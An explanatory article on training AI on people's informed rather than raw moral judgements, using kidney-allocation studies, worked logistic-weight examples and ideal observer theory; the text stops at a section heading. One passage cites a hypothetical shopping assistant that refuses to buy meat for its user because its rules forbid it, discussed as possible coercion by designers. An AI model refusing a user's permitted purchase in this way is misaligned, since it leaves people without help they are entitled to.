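# Idealised preferences and the correction of ignorance in AI trained on human moral judgements

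## How AI learns moral judgements from people, and how ignorance distorts them

Idealised preferences are the preferences a person would have if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned clearly and favoured nobody. The idea comes from moral philosophy, where one tradition judges acts by the reactions of an ideal observer, an imagined judge who is informed, rational and impartial. It matters for artificial intelligence because many AI systems now learn from human judgements, some of them moral, and people often judge without knowing the facts. A system that learns to reproduce such judgements also reproduces any distortions caused by ignorance. One remedy is to train the system on what the same people would judge if they knew more.

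The main practical case is deciding who gets a donated kidney. Roughly 100,000 people in the United States are waiting for one, and hospitals often have to choose between two patients who could use the same kidney. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) proposed an AI that predicts how people would make that choice if they were free of ignorance, confusion and bias.

A moral preference is how someone ranks the options in a moral choice, as shown by their judgement or decision. A raw judgement is the one they give before anyone corrects it. Factual ignorance means not knowing, or being wrong about, a fact relevant to the judgement. An informed judgement is the one the same person would give if they knew the relevant facts and kept the same values.

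### From choices to weights

Researchers usually collect moral judgements by asking people to choose between two described cases. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, set out the standard formal model. Each case is a list of features, such as a patient's age or years on the waiting list. The method assumes that a person has a utility function u, which assigns each case a number, and that they choose case A over case B exactly when u(A) is greater than u(B). The researcher sees only the choices and looks for the function that best reproduces them. "Utility" does not imply utilitarianism here, since a patient's past misconduct can count in u as easily as future benefit.

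In the simplest version u is a weighted sum. Each feature has a weight, and a case's score is the total of its feature values multiplied by their weights. People do not answer with perfect consistency, so the model normally predicts a probability of choice. Under the logistic rule,

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(A) − u(B))).

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2.5 gives 92%.

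Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, did this for kidney exchanges, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors trade donors with one another. They first asked 100 people which attributes of a patient should count and which should not. The top answers for what should count were age, health-related behaviour and general health. The researchers gave each attribute two possible values: 30 or 70 years old; one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis; and no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. These values produce eight possible patients and 28 possible pairs, and the researchers asked another 289 people about all 28 pairs.

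They fitted the Bradley–Terry model, which is the logistic rule in another notation. Each patient type has a positive score p, and respondents choose A over B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). If the young, healthy patient who rarely drank scores 1, the same patient with skin cancer in remission scores 0.24, and the same patient with a history of heavy drinking scores 0.10. Respondents counted five drinks a day against a patient more than skin cancer in remission, though the profiles included no information about how either one affects a transplant.

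Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) still used this design in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, fitting linear weights with about 40 questions per participant. They also gave the participants' answers and written explanations to large language models, but none of the resulting predictors was more accurate than the linear weights.

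A weighted sum is still a simplification. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the American public about kidney allocation, and half of them used thresholds or other non-linear rules. Some considered only whether a patient had dependents, not how many, while others counted children only if the children, or the patient, were young. A linear model can therefore misdescribe the judgements of someone who has every fact right, which is a separate problem from the ignorance that idealisation addresses.

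### From the Moral Machine to language models

The best-known early collection of such choices is the Moral Machine (2018). Participants chose what a self-driving car should do when it must harm either its passengers or pedestrians, and the scenarios varied who the passengers and pedestrians were. Other researchers later trained models on the answers to predict individual and group judgements.

In *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), Jiang and colleagues trained Delphi, a question-answering model, on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations, without a fixed list of features. They took the judgements from existing datasets labelled by crowdworkers and kept the labels as they were, without correcting for what the labellers believed. A critical response, *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), traced all of those datasets partly or wholly to Reddit, and three of them largely to one forum where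 users ask strangers whether they behaved badly.

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) reports that most providers of today's general-purpose models rely heavily on reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, human raters compare two answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and training then rewards the language model for answers that the second model scores highly. One major provider uses Constitutional AI, in which an AI compares the answers using a short list of written principles. Providers disclose too little for outsiders to say what share of a model's behaviour comes from each method.

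Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale add that a comparison does not show why the rater preferred one answer, or whether the reason was good. A rater who chooses an answer because of a false belief therefore produces the same data as one who chooses it knowing the facts. Written principles avoid this problem, though the AI that applies them can also get facts wrong.

Raw judgements enter more directly when someone adjusts a finished model to a moral task. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) tested several language models, all since superseded, on choices about which patient should receive a kidney. The models mostly shared people's preference for younger patients and lighter drinkers, but often differed from people over patients' dependents. Their answers were also far more uniform, with at most about 6% of any model's answers going against the majority choice, compared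 with 17% of human answers. Further training on a small set of human decisions brought the models closer to what people had said, so any mistaken belief behind those decisions would have carried over too.

### Which preferences a model could learn

*Preferences*, a section of an online textbook on AI safety, distinguishes three kinds of preference that a model might aim at. Stated preferences are the ones people express. Revealed preferences are the ones an observer infers from people's choices. Idealised preferences are the ones people would hold with perfect information and judgement, which is a stricter standard than knowing the relevant facts.

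Kidney surveys use stated and revealed preferences together. Freedman and colleagues collected stated preferences by asking which attributes ought to count. They then derived scores from 28 choices, which they treated as revealing something that the respondents had not put into words. The second step has practical value because, as Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg observe, people are better at naming relevant features than at reporting how much each should weigh. In the interviews by Keswani and colleagues, many participants said that assigning weights best matched how they decided, but they could only rank the weights relative to one another.

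Neither what people say nor what they choose filters out their ignorance. Someone who thinks that drinkers' transplants usually fail will say that drinking should count against a patient, and will choose accordingly. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, lists revealed and ideal preferences as different possible targets for AI. He argues that learning from people's existing choices cannot by itself make an AI ethical, because people could be mistaken. This argument applies to mistakes about what matters as well as to factual ignorance.

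### Ignorance, confusion, partiality and disagreement

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg begin with a real surgeon who had to decide, at three in the morning, which of his patients would get the kidney of someone who had just died in a car crash. He had no time to read the charts, he was groggy, and he presumably liked some of his patients more than others. Facts would correct his ignorance of what was in the charts. Grogginess can cause confusion, which can persist even when someone has all the facts. Too much detail can also cause confusion, as when someone faces nine features of each patient and fixes on one. More medical information would not correct partiality either. Some of the people whom Keswani and colleagues interviewed worried that they favoured patients with dependents because they were parents themselves.

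Differences in values can easily be mistaken for errors, as interviewees' views on past drinking show. To some, a history of drinking or smoking suggested that the patient might not look after the new kidney. Others held patients accountable for what they had done, especially if they had known the risk. Still others would not count past habits, or asked only whether the patient had sought treatment. Suppose it turned out that former heavy drinkers do almost as well after a transplant as anyone else. The first group would have reason to change their answer, but the second would not, and a "correction" that changed the second group's answer anyway would override their values.

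A choice against the drinker looks the same whether it stems from a belief or a value, so choices alone cannot separate the two (the identification problem). Pooling people's answers makes the difference even harder to see. As *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) notes, Freedman and colleagues estimated a single set of scores from everyone's answers, so a disagreement about responsibility ends up as a moderate weight on drinking.

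### A worked example: the patient who drank

All the numbers in this example are invented, including the medical ones. Respondents choose which of two kidney patients should receive a transplant. The patients are alike except that one drank heavily before diagnosis. The question does not state the transplant's chance of success. Respondents believe that heavy drinking lowers it by 20 percentage points, but it actually lowers it by 5. They give each percentage point a weight of 0.1, and responsibility for one's illness a weight of 0.5.

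The description mentions drinking and leaves out success, so the model loads both concerns onto drinking:

- fitted weight against the drinker: 0.5 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.5
- informed weight against the drinker: 0.5 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.0

Under the logistic rule, respondents choose the other patient 92% of the time. If they knew the true figure, they would do so 73% of the time. Their values are the same in both cases, so 1.5 of the 2.5 points the model has learned come from a mistake about medicine.

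In this example the drinker loses on both sets of weights, but by less on the informed ones. A factor in the drinker's favour can change the outcome. Suppose the drinker is also the younger patient, and the age difference is worth 1.5. The drinker then trails by 1.0 on the fitted weights and gets the kidney in 27% of choices, but leads by 0.5 on the informed weights and gets it in 62%. Such reversals matter more than the exact size of a weight. When Freedman and colleagues ran their scores through a simulated kidney exchange, the results depended mainly on the ranking of the patient types, and changing the gaps between their scores made very little difference.

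### Why a larger survey does not help

Random mistakes largely cancel out over enough respondents. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, showed people the same kidney scenarios in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Participants departed from their own usual answer about 10 to 18% of the time on average in controversial scenarios, and 1% or less in the uncontroversial scenarios of the second study. If people are equally likely to slip whichever patient they usually choose, their slips pull the vote shares towards an even split, which shrinks the fitted weights but leaves the same patient ahead.

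Scattered beliefs behave in a similar way. In the example, each respondent's estimate of the harm from drinking is 5 + 15 + e, where 5 is the true figure, 15 is the shared error, and e is a personal deviation that averages zero. If e is typically about 10 points, its mean is typically about 1 point over 100 independent respondents and about 0.1 over 10,000. Averaging does not reduce the 15, because it is present in every answer. The average belief therefore settles at 20, and a larger survey only gives a more precise measurement of the wrong weight.

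Freedman and colleagues connect their method with work that treats voting as a way to estimate an underlying truth. The usual argument for trusting such a vote assumes that voters' errors are largely independent, but people who picked up the same stereotype about drinkers do not err independently. The survey behind the real kidney data recorded choices between patients and did not ask what respondents thought drinking does to a transplant, so its weights may contain a large shared error of this kind or hardly any.

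### Stating the missing fact

An easy fix for the invented case is to print each patient's chance of success in the question. Drinking then no longer has to stand in for success, and the model can learn 0.5 for drinking and 0.1 per point for the chance of success. Boerstler and colleagues did something close to this in their first study, where each profile gave the decades of life the patient could expect to gain as well as the number of drinks per day. Zilberstein and colleagues went further and asked participants to compare the overall results of allocation policies, such as deaths on the waiting list, instead of individual patients, so participants didn't have to guess how a patient's habits affect the result. Respondents would have little reason to object to seeing success rates, since almost all of those whom Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg surveyed agreed that the likelihood of success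 should count.

Some error would remain, because respondents may not believe the printed figure and may fill other gaps with guesses. In interviews by Keswani and colleagues, four of the 20 participants said they needed more information to settle a hard case. Even the weight on responsibility depends partly on a fact, since blaming a patient for the illness presupposes that drinking caused it. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg point out that nobody can be certain of that in an individual case.

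The fix also requires the survey's designer to know beforehand which facts people are missing. That is reasonable with two patients and a handful of attributes, but nobody could do it for Delphi's 1.7 million everyday situations, or for the open-ended answers that raters compare to train a language model.

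## The case for correcting judgements before training on them

Researchers can correct a person's ignorance before they answer a survey question by including the missing fact in it. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose making most corrections after people answer. Researchers would collect judgements as people make them, fit a model to each person's answers, and then adjust the model until it predicts what that person would say without ignorance, confusion or bias.

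They chose a hybrid method after rejecting two simpler designs. The first was to program moral principles into a computer, but moral theorists disagree about which principles to use. The second was to have a deep-learning system find its own patterns in thousands of cases that people had judged. That takes a huge amount of data, since any word in a description might matter, and the system could not give a patient the reasons for a decision against them. In the hybrid method, people supply the features that matter, and machine learning determines how much weight each one gets.

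### From a list of features to a model of each person

The work begins by asking people which features of a patient should count and which should not, the two questions that Freedman and colleagues put to their first respondents. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg planned to ask the general public, as well as doctors and hospital administrators, some of them involved in transplants. The answers show which features the model should use and which it should exclude because people themselves regard their influence as a bias.

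Open answers are often vague, and different people describe the same feature in different words, so the researchers edit the list. They clarify the wording, merge duplicates, and add features that philosophers have proposed and that respondents might have named if they had thought of them. Editing can introduce the researchers' own assumptions. To limit this, they show the edited list to new participants, who say whether each feature is relevant and what they would add or remove. They repeat this if necessary.

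A preliminary survey had already produced a rough version of the final lists:

| Participants' answer | Features |
|---|---|
| Should count (almost all agreed) | urgency of need, time on the waiting list, likelihood of success, age, current health, life expectancy and quality of life after the transplant |
| Should count (most agreed) | smoking, drug abuse and alcohol abuse, before or after diagnosis |
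| Should not count (the vast majority agreed) | race, gender, sexual orientation, religion, political beliefs, wealth, reliance on government assistance |
| Disputed | mental health, violent or non-violent crime, number of child or elderly dependents |

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg give no percentages, and they warn that another sample might answer differently. They also point out that agreement that a feature matters doesn't show why it matters to people. Age, for example, may matter only as a sign of how long the patient will live. They suggest testing this by varying life expectancy separately from age and health. A respondent who uses age this way is relying on a medical belief that could be wrong.

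Researchers next ask about cases in which the features conflict, with one patient ahead on some and behind on others. Asking about every possible conflict soon becomes impossible. Boerstler and colleagues, who later ran surveys of this kind, used four features with three values each in their first study, which gives 6,561 possible comparisons. Their second study used five finer-grained features, which gives 5.76 million. Researchers therefore ask about a small selection and use a model to predict the rest. On the website where Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's team collected its data, participants could also flip a coin instead of choosing, which shows when they see no significant difference between two patients.

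Researchers then use machine learning to fit a separate model to each participant. The model has to capture which features actually influence that person's judgements, rather than which ones they say do, and how the features interact. For example, having several children may count in a patient's favour, but not if the patient has a conviction for child abuse. Because the model uses features that people named themselves, a doctor can see which ones produced a given answer. Researchers can also combine the individual models into a model of a group, though Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg leave open how best to do this.

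### The corrections

So far, the model predicts raw judgements. To correct it for ignorance, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg suggest either testing how much participants know or giving them different amounts of information, from none to a great deal, and seeing how their judgements differ. If a judgement changes when the person learns more, the original judgement depended on ignorance. They add that the new information must be relevant and that participants must see it as relevant.

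Researchers could test for confusion with a different experiment, in which participants see some pairs of patients who differ in three features and others who differ in six or nine. If a participant gives one feature great weight only when there are nine to consider, it is probably because the participant felt overwhelmed. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg admit that this evidence is ambiguous, because a feature may reasonably matter more in combination with some features than with others.

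The simplest precaution against bias is to hide features such as race and religion from the participants. Other features can still reveal the same information. A postal code, for example, can indicate race and wealth. The researchers would therefore compare the chances of a black and a white patient who are otherwise alike, and adjust the model if they differ. This check requires a record of the patients' race.

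Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg call these suggestions rough and far from conclusive, and say they had not tested all of them. They claim only that researchers could in principle gather the information the corrections require.

They nevertheless want to extend the method from kidneys to other scarce treatments and to law, business and military decisions, under the name "artificial improved democracy". In each area, researchers would ask people to describe moral problems and name the relevant features, edit the features, construct conflicts between them, ask which act is wrong, extract a model of each person, and improve the models on new cases. The proposal calls this a democracy because it starts from surveys of the public. The "improved" refers to correcting the models for ignorance, confusion and partiality, which the proposal mentions only after those seven steps, as something researchers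 "could also" do.

Later kidney research by Sinnott-Armstrong and his colleagues has mostly dealt with the earlier steps. Boerstler and colleagues tested whether people give the same answers twice. Keswani and colleagues used simulations to study which comparisons to ask about, and interviews to study how people reach a decision. None of these studies compared informed with uninformed participants. The book *Moral AI* (2024), which Sinnott-Armstrong wrote with the data scientist Jana Schaich Borg and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, presents the method to a general audience. According to Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics education site at the University of Texas, the book's chapter on human morality explains how one might combine principles with learning from cases, again using kidneys as the example. On this evidence, the correction for ignorance has been proposed but not yet carried out.

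### Four premises

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg do not set their argument out in numbered steps, but it needs four claims:

1. Some moral judgements rest on false or missing facts.
2. People themselves reject judgements that rest on ignorance.
3. Researchers can predict people's informed judgements well enough.
4. An AI should follow people's standards and not their mistakes.

If all four are true, an AI that learns morality from people should learn from their predicted informed judgements rather than their raw ones.

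It is hard to deny that some judgements rest on false or missing facts. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg cite research by Lynn Jansen on cancer patients who join early-phase drug trials. These trials are very unlikely to help the patients who join them, yet those patients often expect a great deal of benefit. They are making a choice about their own treatment, but facts also shape judgements about other people. Keswani and colleagues told all their interviewees that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. Four of the 20 then treated time on the waiting list as important only once it fell in that range. Without the figure, they would have had to guess when waiting becomes dangerous or ignore the question.

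These examples do not show how common the problem is. If ignorance distorts only a few judgements, or distorts them only slightly, the argument still holds, but the correction may not be worth the errors it introduces.

### Whether people reject their own ignorance

People often dismiss an opponent's moral view by saying that the opponent doesn't know the facts. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg take this as a sign that people regard ignorance as a defect in a moral judgement, so correcting for it would only "help them apply their own standards" rather than impose outside ones. They compare raw judgements to the slips people make when speaking a language they know perfectly well.

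But they concede in the same passage that people fail to apply these standards to themselves. People may accept the standards for everyone and not notice when they fall short, in which case a correction gives them something they already want. Or they may complain about ignorance mainly to win arguments, and would not give up a judgement of their own because they had made it in ignorance. The comparison with language works only in the first case. A speaker who has mangled a sentence will usually recognise the slip when somebody points it out, and this recognition makes it a slip by the speaker's own standards.

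The evidence for correcting bias is stronger than the evidence for correcting ignorance. In the preliminary survey, people rejected race, gender and wealth as grounds for a decision, and the rule they were setting would also bind their own choices. Keswani and colleagues interviewed some parents who worried about favouring other parents and hoped an AI would be more objective than they were. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg support correcting ignorance with an observation about how people argue, without survey evidence.

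People can also accept a general standard without accepting a particular correction. Those who hold heavy drinkers responsible for their illness, for instance, may not see success rates as relevant, so the condition that people must see the new information as relevant is important. A researcher who informs participants in person can check whether they do, whereas using a model to correct the judgements of people who never received the information means assuming that they would.

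### Judgements that change from day to day

The idea that ignorance obscures people's own standards also assumes that those standards are reasonably stable. Boerstler and colleagues tested this for decisions about which patient should get a kidney. Participants made 60 choices in each session. Six of the comparisons were repeated in every session, with the patients and features reordered to make the repetition less likely to be noticed. Three of the six had an obvious answer and three were meant to divide opinion. The analysis covers the 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second who gave at least 300 answers.

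People seldom departed from their usual answer except in the hard cases. The averages for those cases don't show how much individuals differed, since some people never changed their answer to a hard case and others split their answers evenly. In the second study, only five of the 52 participants answered each of the six comparisons the same way every time. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2023) had earlier found something similar for dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others, where 8 to 20% of participants switched sides.

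Carelessness does not seem to explain the inconsistency. In the hard cases of the second study, people took longer when they departed from their usual choice. In one case, they averaged 13.7 seconds for these answers, against 9.1 for their usual answer. They also had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. They were least consistent when their fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores, and the correlation between the score gap and consistency was 0.43.

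Some of those participants may have been indifferent. Someone who considers two patients equally deserving but has to pick one may pick the other tomorrow without having changed their mind. Boerstler and colleagues raise this possibility. Their surveys forced a choice, whereas the coin-flip option on the earlier website would have let people say they had no preference.

In a further analysis, the researchers fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions over all possible pairs of patients. Two models of the same person agreed about 80% of the time on average. Models of two different people, which drew on all of each person's sessions, agreed about 74% of the time. The small gap between these figures may make people seem less consistent than they are, because a model based on one session's 60 answers is imprecise. When the researchers simulated respondents who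 always followed a fixed rule, even their session models agreed only about 88% of the time. Real people look considerably steadier when their 80% is compared with this figure instead of 100%.

This instability creates a practical difficulty for correcting ignorance. Suppose that someone makes their usual choice 86% of the time, which is about the average for the hard cases in the second study, and that each answer is independent of the last. The chance that they answer differently on two occasions is

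2 × 0.86 × 0.14 ≈ 24%.

If a researcher asks this person about a hard case, tells them a fact, and asks again, there is a one-in-four chance that their answer will change even if the fact made no difference. Counting everyone who changes their answer would therefore exaggerate the effect of ignorance. The researcher needs a second group who answer twice without being told the fact, so that they can subtract the ordinary amount of change.

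### Preferences still being formed

The interviews include people's own explanations of some of these changes. Between January and July 2024, Keswani and colleagues asked each interviewee to imagine sitting on a hospital committee writing rules for kidney allocation. The interviewees said which features should count, then decided three cases, explaining their reasons as they went. Two of the cases came from Boerstler and colleagues' unstable comparisons. Four of the 20 interviewees changed an opinion they had expressed earlier in the conversation, and six expressed uncertainty about their judgements.

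One participant had said that a patient's weekly working hours should not matter, but while comparing two patients began to treat working hours as a sign of how good the patient's life would be after the transplant. Working hours had become relevant because of a belief about what they indicate, not because the participant had abandoned a value. If that belief is true, the change is itself a small correction of ignorance. Two others changed their minds about dependents when the interviewer asked for their reasons.

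Answers that people give before they have thought a problem through can mislead a model for some time. Keswani and colleagues simulated respondents whose preferences settled only after several comparisons, and tested methods that choose each new question based on earlier answers. One method recovered quickly when there were few features. But when there were many features and preferences changed drastically, the methods did no better than asking questions at random, and sometimes did worse, because they kept relying on answers that no longer applied.

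Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, make a more radical argument from psychology against a proposed program that would give people moral advice based on values they had entered beforehand. They argue that people are never free of bias and able to report their "true" values, because they construct their values afresh from the situation and the options before them. On this view, variation with context is a useful part of moral thinking, not a defect for a machine to remove.

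Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg avoid part of this criticism because their system infers people's values from many choices instead of asking people to state them. But they want to recover "deeply-held values", and if people make up their values as they go along, there may be nothing definite to recover. Evidence from Boerstler and colleagues suggests that this is true of some decisions and not others. Almost nobody wavers when one patient is clearly the better candidate, so something in people's judgement is stable. In a close case, the informed judgement may be no more definite than the raw one, in which case a firm answer from a model would overstate how definite the person's judgement is.

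### How good the prediction has to be

Models can predict raw judgements fairly well. In Boerstler and colleagues' two studies, the individual models reached average accuracies of 91% and 89%. Predictions of informed judgements are harder to check, because people have not made those judgements yet. The only direct test is to inform some people and see whether the model predicted their answers.

How accurate is "well enough"? The invented example of the patient who drank gives a rough idea. There the raw weight against the drinker was 2.5 and the informed weight 1.0, because respondents overestimated the harm from drinking by 15 percentage points, each worth 0.1. Suppose that the designer does not know the true size of the error and has to estimate it. The corrected weight is then

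2.5 − 0.1 × (estimated error in percentage points).

Two decisions depend on this number. When the patients are otherwise alike, the informed respondents favour the one who did not drink. The model makes the same choice if the weight is above zero, which requires an estimate below 25 points. When the drinker is also the younger patient, with an advantage of 1.5 for age, the informed respondents favour the drinker. The model makes the same choice if the weight is below 1.5, which requires an estimate above 10 points. Any estimate between 10 and 25 points therefore produces the right choice in both cases, even if it differs from the true figure of 15.

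That margin is comfortable because the example contains only two decisions and neither is very close. With many patients, some pairs will be nearly tied, and a small mistake will reverse their order. Overestimating the error can also do more harm than leaving the weight alone. If the designer estimates the error at more than 30 points, the corrected weight ends up further from 1.0 than the raw weight was, and the model counts heavy drinking in a patient's favour.

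### The right to have one's actual view counted

Even a perfect prediction of people's informed judgements is open to a political objection. In an election, officials count the votes people cast, not the votes they would have cast if they had read more. A campaigner may try to change an ignorant voter's mind, but the voter still casts the vote. Training an AI on predicted informed judgements appears to skip this step by deciding for people what they would have said.

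Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, distinguish democratic approaches, in which the people affected decide what rules an AI follows, from "epistocratic" ones, which leave the decision to moral theories or moral experts. Artificial improved democracy falls between the two, because the public decides which features count and how much, while the researchers supply facts. Deferring to a transplant doctor about survival rates is much less contentious than deferring to a philosopher about what patients deserve, so the objection to deferring to experts is weaker if the correction changes only beliefs about the facts.

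The reason for giving people a say also matters. One reason is that it leads to better decisions. Condorcet's jury theorem supports this by showing that if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. With 101 voters who are each right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time. If a false belief lowers each voter's accuracy to 45%, the majority is right only about 16% of the time. Someone who values public judgement for its results therefore has good reason to want it informed. Steingrüber and Baum note, however, that the theorem also assumes there is a correct answer to vote on, which people who disagree about morality may not accept.

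The other reason concerns participation, not results. Steingrüber and Baum explain that, since nobody can prove which moral rules are correct, supporters of democracy hope to justify an AI's rules on the grounds that the people subject to them helped choose them. A prediction cannot justify the rules in the same way. If a model changes someone's answer because it predicts that they would have changed it themselves, that person has not taken part in the change, even if the prediction is accurate.

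Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg give a partial answer, arguing that the public has some right to have its *values* represented because it pays for public hospitals. Suppose a man wants kidneys to go where they will do the most good, and rejects former drinkers only because he wrongly thinks their transplants fail. Following his raw judgement would defeat that aim, so if representing people means acting on their values, correcting his judgement represents him better than following it.

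This is convincing when a survey serves as evidence of what people value, because raw survey answers have limited democratic authority. Freedman and colleagues' kidney weights came from respondents whom nobody had elected or authorised to decide anything, so correcting the weights takes no vote away from anyone. The objection becomes serious when an institution presents the corrected result as the public's decision, because it then claims the authority of a choice the public has not made. The proper remedy is to give people the facts and let them decide.

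Information also cannot settle every disagreement. In the preliminary survey, participants largely agreed about race and the likelihood of success but were divided over crime and dependents. Facts might narrow some of those divisions, but others concern what people deserve or whether parents should come first. Steingrüber and Baum warn that the rules everyone affected could agree on may be too limited to guide an AI. Filling the remaining gaps would require more than correcting ignorance.

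### When the AI advises and when it acts

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's main reply to worries about authority is that the doctor still decides. They imagine the surgeon at three in the morning consulting an AI trained on the surgeon's own judgements in hundreds of earlier cases. If the AI agrees with the surgeon's choice, the surgeon can be more confident. If it disagrees, the surgeon has a reason to think again and perhaps to ask an ethics committee, if there is time.

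The reply is strong for this version of the system because the model represents only one surgeon, who can reject its advice. If the system shows which features produced an answer, the surgeon can also check it for mistakes. The model isn't meant to represent the public, so no one else's vote is affected.

Having the final say still offers less protection than it seems to. A tired, hurried surgeon can use advice but will also find it hard to question. Liu and colleagues point out that a person who officially makes the final decision may accept a machine's advice without reflection, although they may also reject or ignore it. Kidney judgements in particular seem open to influence. Boerstler and colleagues cite work by Chan and colleagues (2020), who found that people's answers varied with the kind and source of the feedback they received.

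As encouragement, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg compare their system to satellite navigation, which drivers often follow even when their instinct is to turn the other way. But a driver who always follows the directions no longer chooses the route. A surgeon may also never discover that the system's advice was bad, whereas a driver would notice arriving in the wrong town. Critics have raised similar fears about undetected mistakes and the loss of moral skill, but Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg consider them overblown and think the benefits outweigh them.

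The reply does not apply when an AI acts on its own. Matching donors and patients in a large kidney exchange is too complex for a person to do by hand, so algorithms already help with it. If designers put corrected weights into such an algorithm to choose between possible matches, doctors may not review each choice. Likewise, people may not check every answer from a language model that handles millions of questions, or every action of a software agent that carries out a task without stopping for approval. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg say that they would not want to hand kidney decisions over to an AI completely in the foreseeable future, so their defence was never meant to cover these cases. Of the 20 people Keswani and colleagues interviewed, 13 thought that AI could be useful in kidney allocation, and 17 wanted it used carefully, with substantial human oversight.

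Steingrüber and Baum suggest another way to judge an AI that acts without asking. In their example, a shopping assistant refuses to buy meat because its rules forbid it. Whether its designers are coercing the user depends on the alternatives. If the user can easily switch to another assistant or walk to the shop, the refusal is only an inconvenience, but if everyone has to shop through this one system, the designers have restricted what the user can do. By this test, a corrected chatbot that competes with many others needs less justification than a corrected national system for allocating kidneys. A patient on the waiting list cannot take their case to a different algorithm, and the corrected rule applies whether or not the patient or the public has agreed to the correction.

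## What an informed preference is, and whether each person has only one

Correcting people's judgements for ignorance makes sense only if there is a definite judgement they would make if they knew the facts. Philosophers worked on this idea long before it was applied to training AI. Many of them held that a thing is good for someone because that person wants it, so they had to explain how people can still want the wrong things. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that the two are incompatible and the marriage would fail. Someone else may have no desire for pineapple only because they have never tasted it. The usual solution is to ask what these people would want if they knew more. Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century moral philosopher, required "a perfect forecast, emotional as well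 as intellectual" of what getting the thing would be like.

How far this changes a moral judgement depends on what "knowing more" includes. Anna is one respondent in the invented survey about the patient who drank. She gives the kidney to the other patient, partly because she thinks drinking lowers the chance of success by 20 percentage points, when the true figure is 5, and partly because she holds people responsible for an illness they helped to cause. Correcting the medical belief cuts her weight against the drinker from 2.5 to 1.0, and half of the remaining weight comes from her view about responsibility. Roderick Firth, Richard Brandt, Peter Railton and Michael Smith each described a more ambitious correction, and the four corrections would have different effects on the weight she gives to responsibility.

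### Four versions of the ideal

Firth (1951), in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer*, imagined an observer who knows every non-ethical fact and can picture all of them vividly, including what everyone affected feels. The observer is also disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, but otherwise a normal human being. Firth had to exclude ethical facts because an observer who already knew what was wrong could not help explain what "wrong" means. He proposed that calling an act wrong means, roughly, that any such observer would react against it. Anna's own weights don't affect whether an act is wrong in this sense. If ideal observers would object to passing over the drinker, she is mistaken, and her mistake may just as easily be about responsibility as about medicine.

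Brandt started from the person's own desires. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) he called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly brings to mind the relevant facts and logic. The repetition is needed because a desire can outlast the belief that produced it, as when someone who knows that a spider is harmless still recoils from it. Under this treatment, Anna's medical worry should shrink to what the facts support. Her view of responsibility may or may not survive. If she formed it by generalising from one drunken uncle, repeatedly reflecting on how people usually come to drink might remove it, even though she would now call it one of her values.

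In *Facts and Values* (1986), Railton added a second role, in which a fully informed version of the person considers what the actual person should want in their actual situation. The informed version can want the actual person to have a different preference from their own. An Anna who knew everything could tell which patients were responsible for their illness, and might count it against them. But she would also know that the actual Anna cannot tell and tends to guess from appearances, so she might want the actual Anna to ignore drinking altogether. Railton meant this as an account of what is good for the person advised, so applying it to a judgement about two strangers goes beyond its original purpose.

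Michael Smith claimed in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that fully rational people would converge on the same desires about what to do in given circumstances. Suppose that Ben knows as much medicine as Anna's doctors and gives no weight to responsibility. Railton could accept that Anna's and Ben's ideal advisers disagree. On Smith's view, at least one of them must still be reasoning badly. He also held that if fully rational people would not converge, there are no moral facts of the kind people assume. Observed disagreement cannot refute his claim that they would converge, because nobody is fully rational. For the same reason, AI developers cannot rely on convergence to settle a dispute between Anna and Ben.

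### Making an act right, or showing that it is

Philosophers who appeal to the disapproval of ideal judges may mean that it makes an act wrong or, more weakly, that it is good evidence that the act is wrong, much as an experienced doctor's opinion is good evidence of a disease without causing it. Firth made the stronger claim as part of an account of what moral words mean. Ben-Moshe, in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, also makes it, but as an account of what makes moral judgements correct, and he grants that he has not conclusively ruled out the alternative. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, whose kidney method was inspired by the ideal observer, write instead about when people are *justified in believing* that an act is wrong, which is compatible with both claims.

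The difference matters once Anna has all her facts right and still counts responsibility against the drinker. If her informed view makes it right for her to do so, the question is settled. If her view is only evidence of what is right, she may still be wrong, and other people's informed opinions are evidence too.

A designer can train an AI on informed judgements without accepting either claim. The designer only has to assume that Anna's informed judgement represents what she cares about better than her raw one does, which could be true even if she cares about the wrong things.

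### One ideal for everyone, or one each

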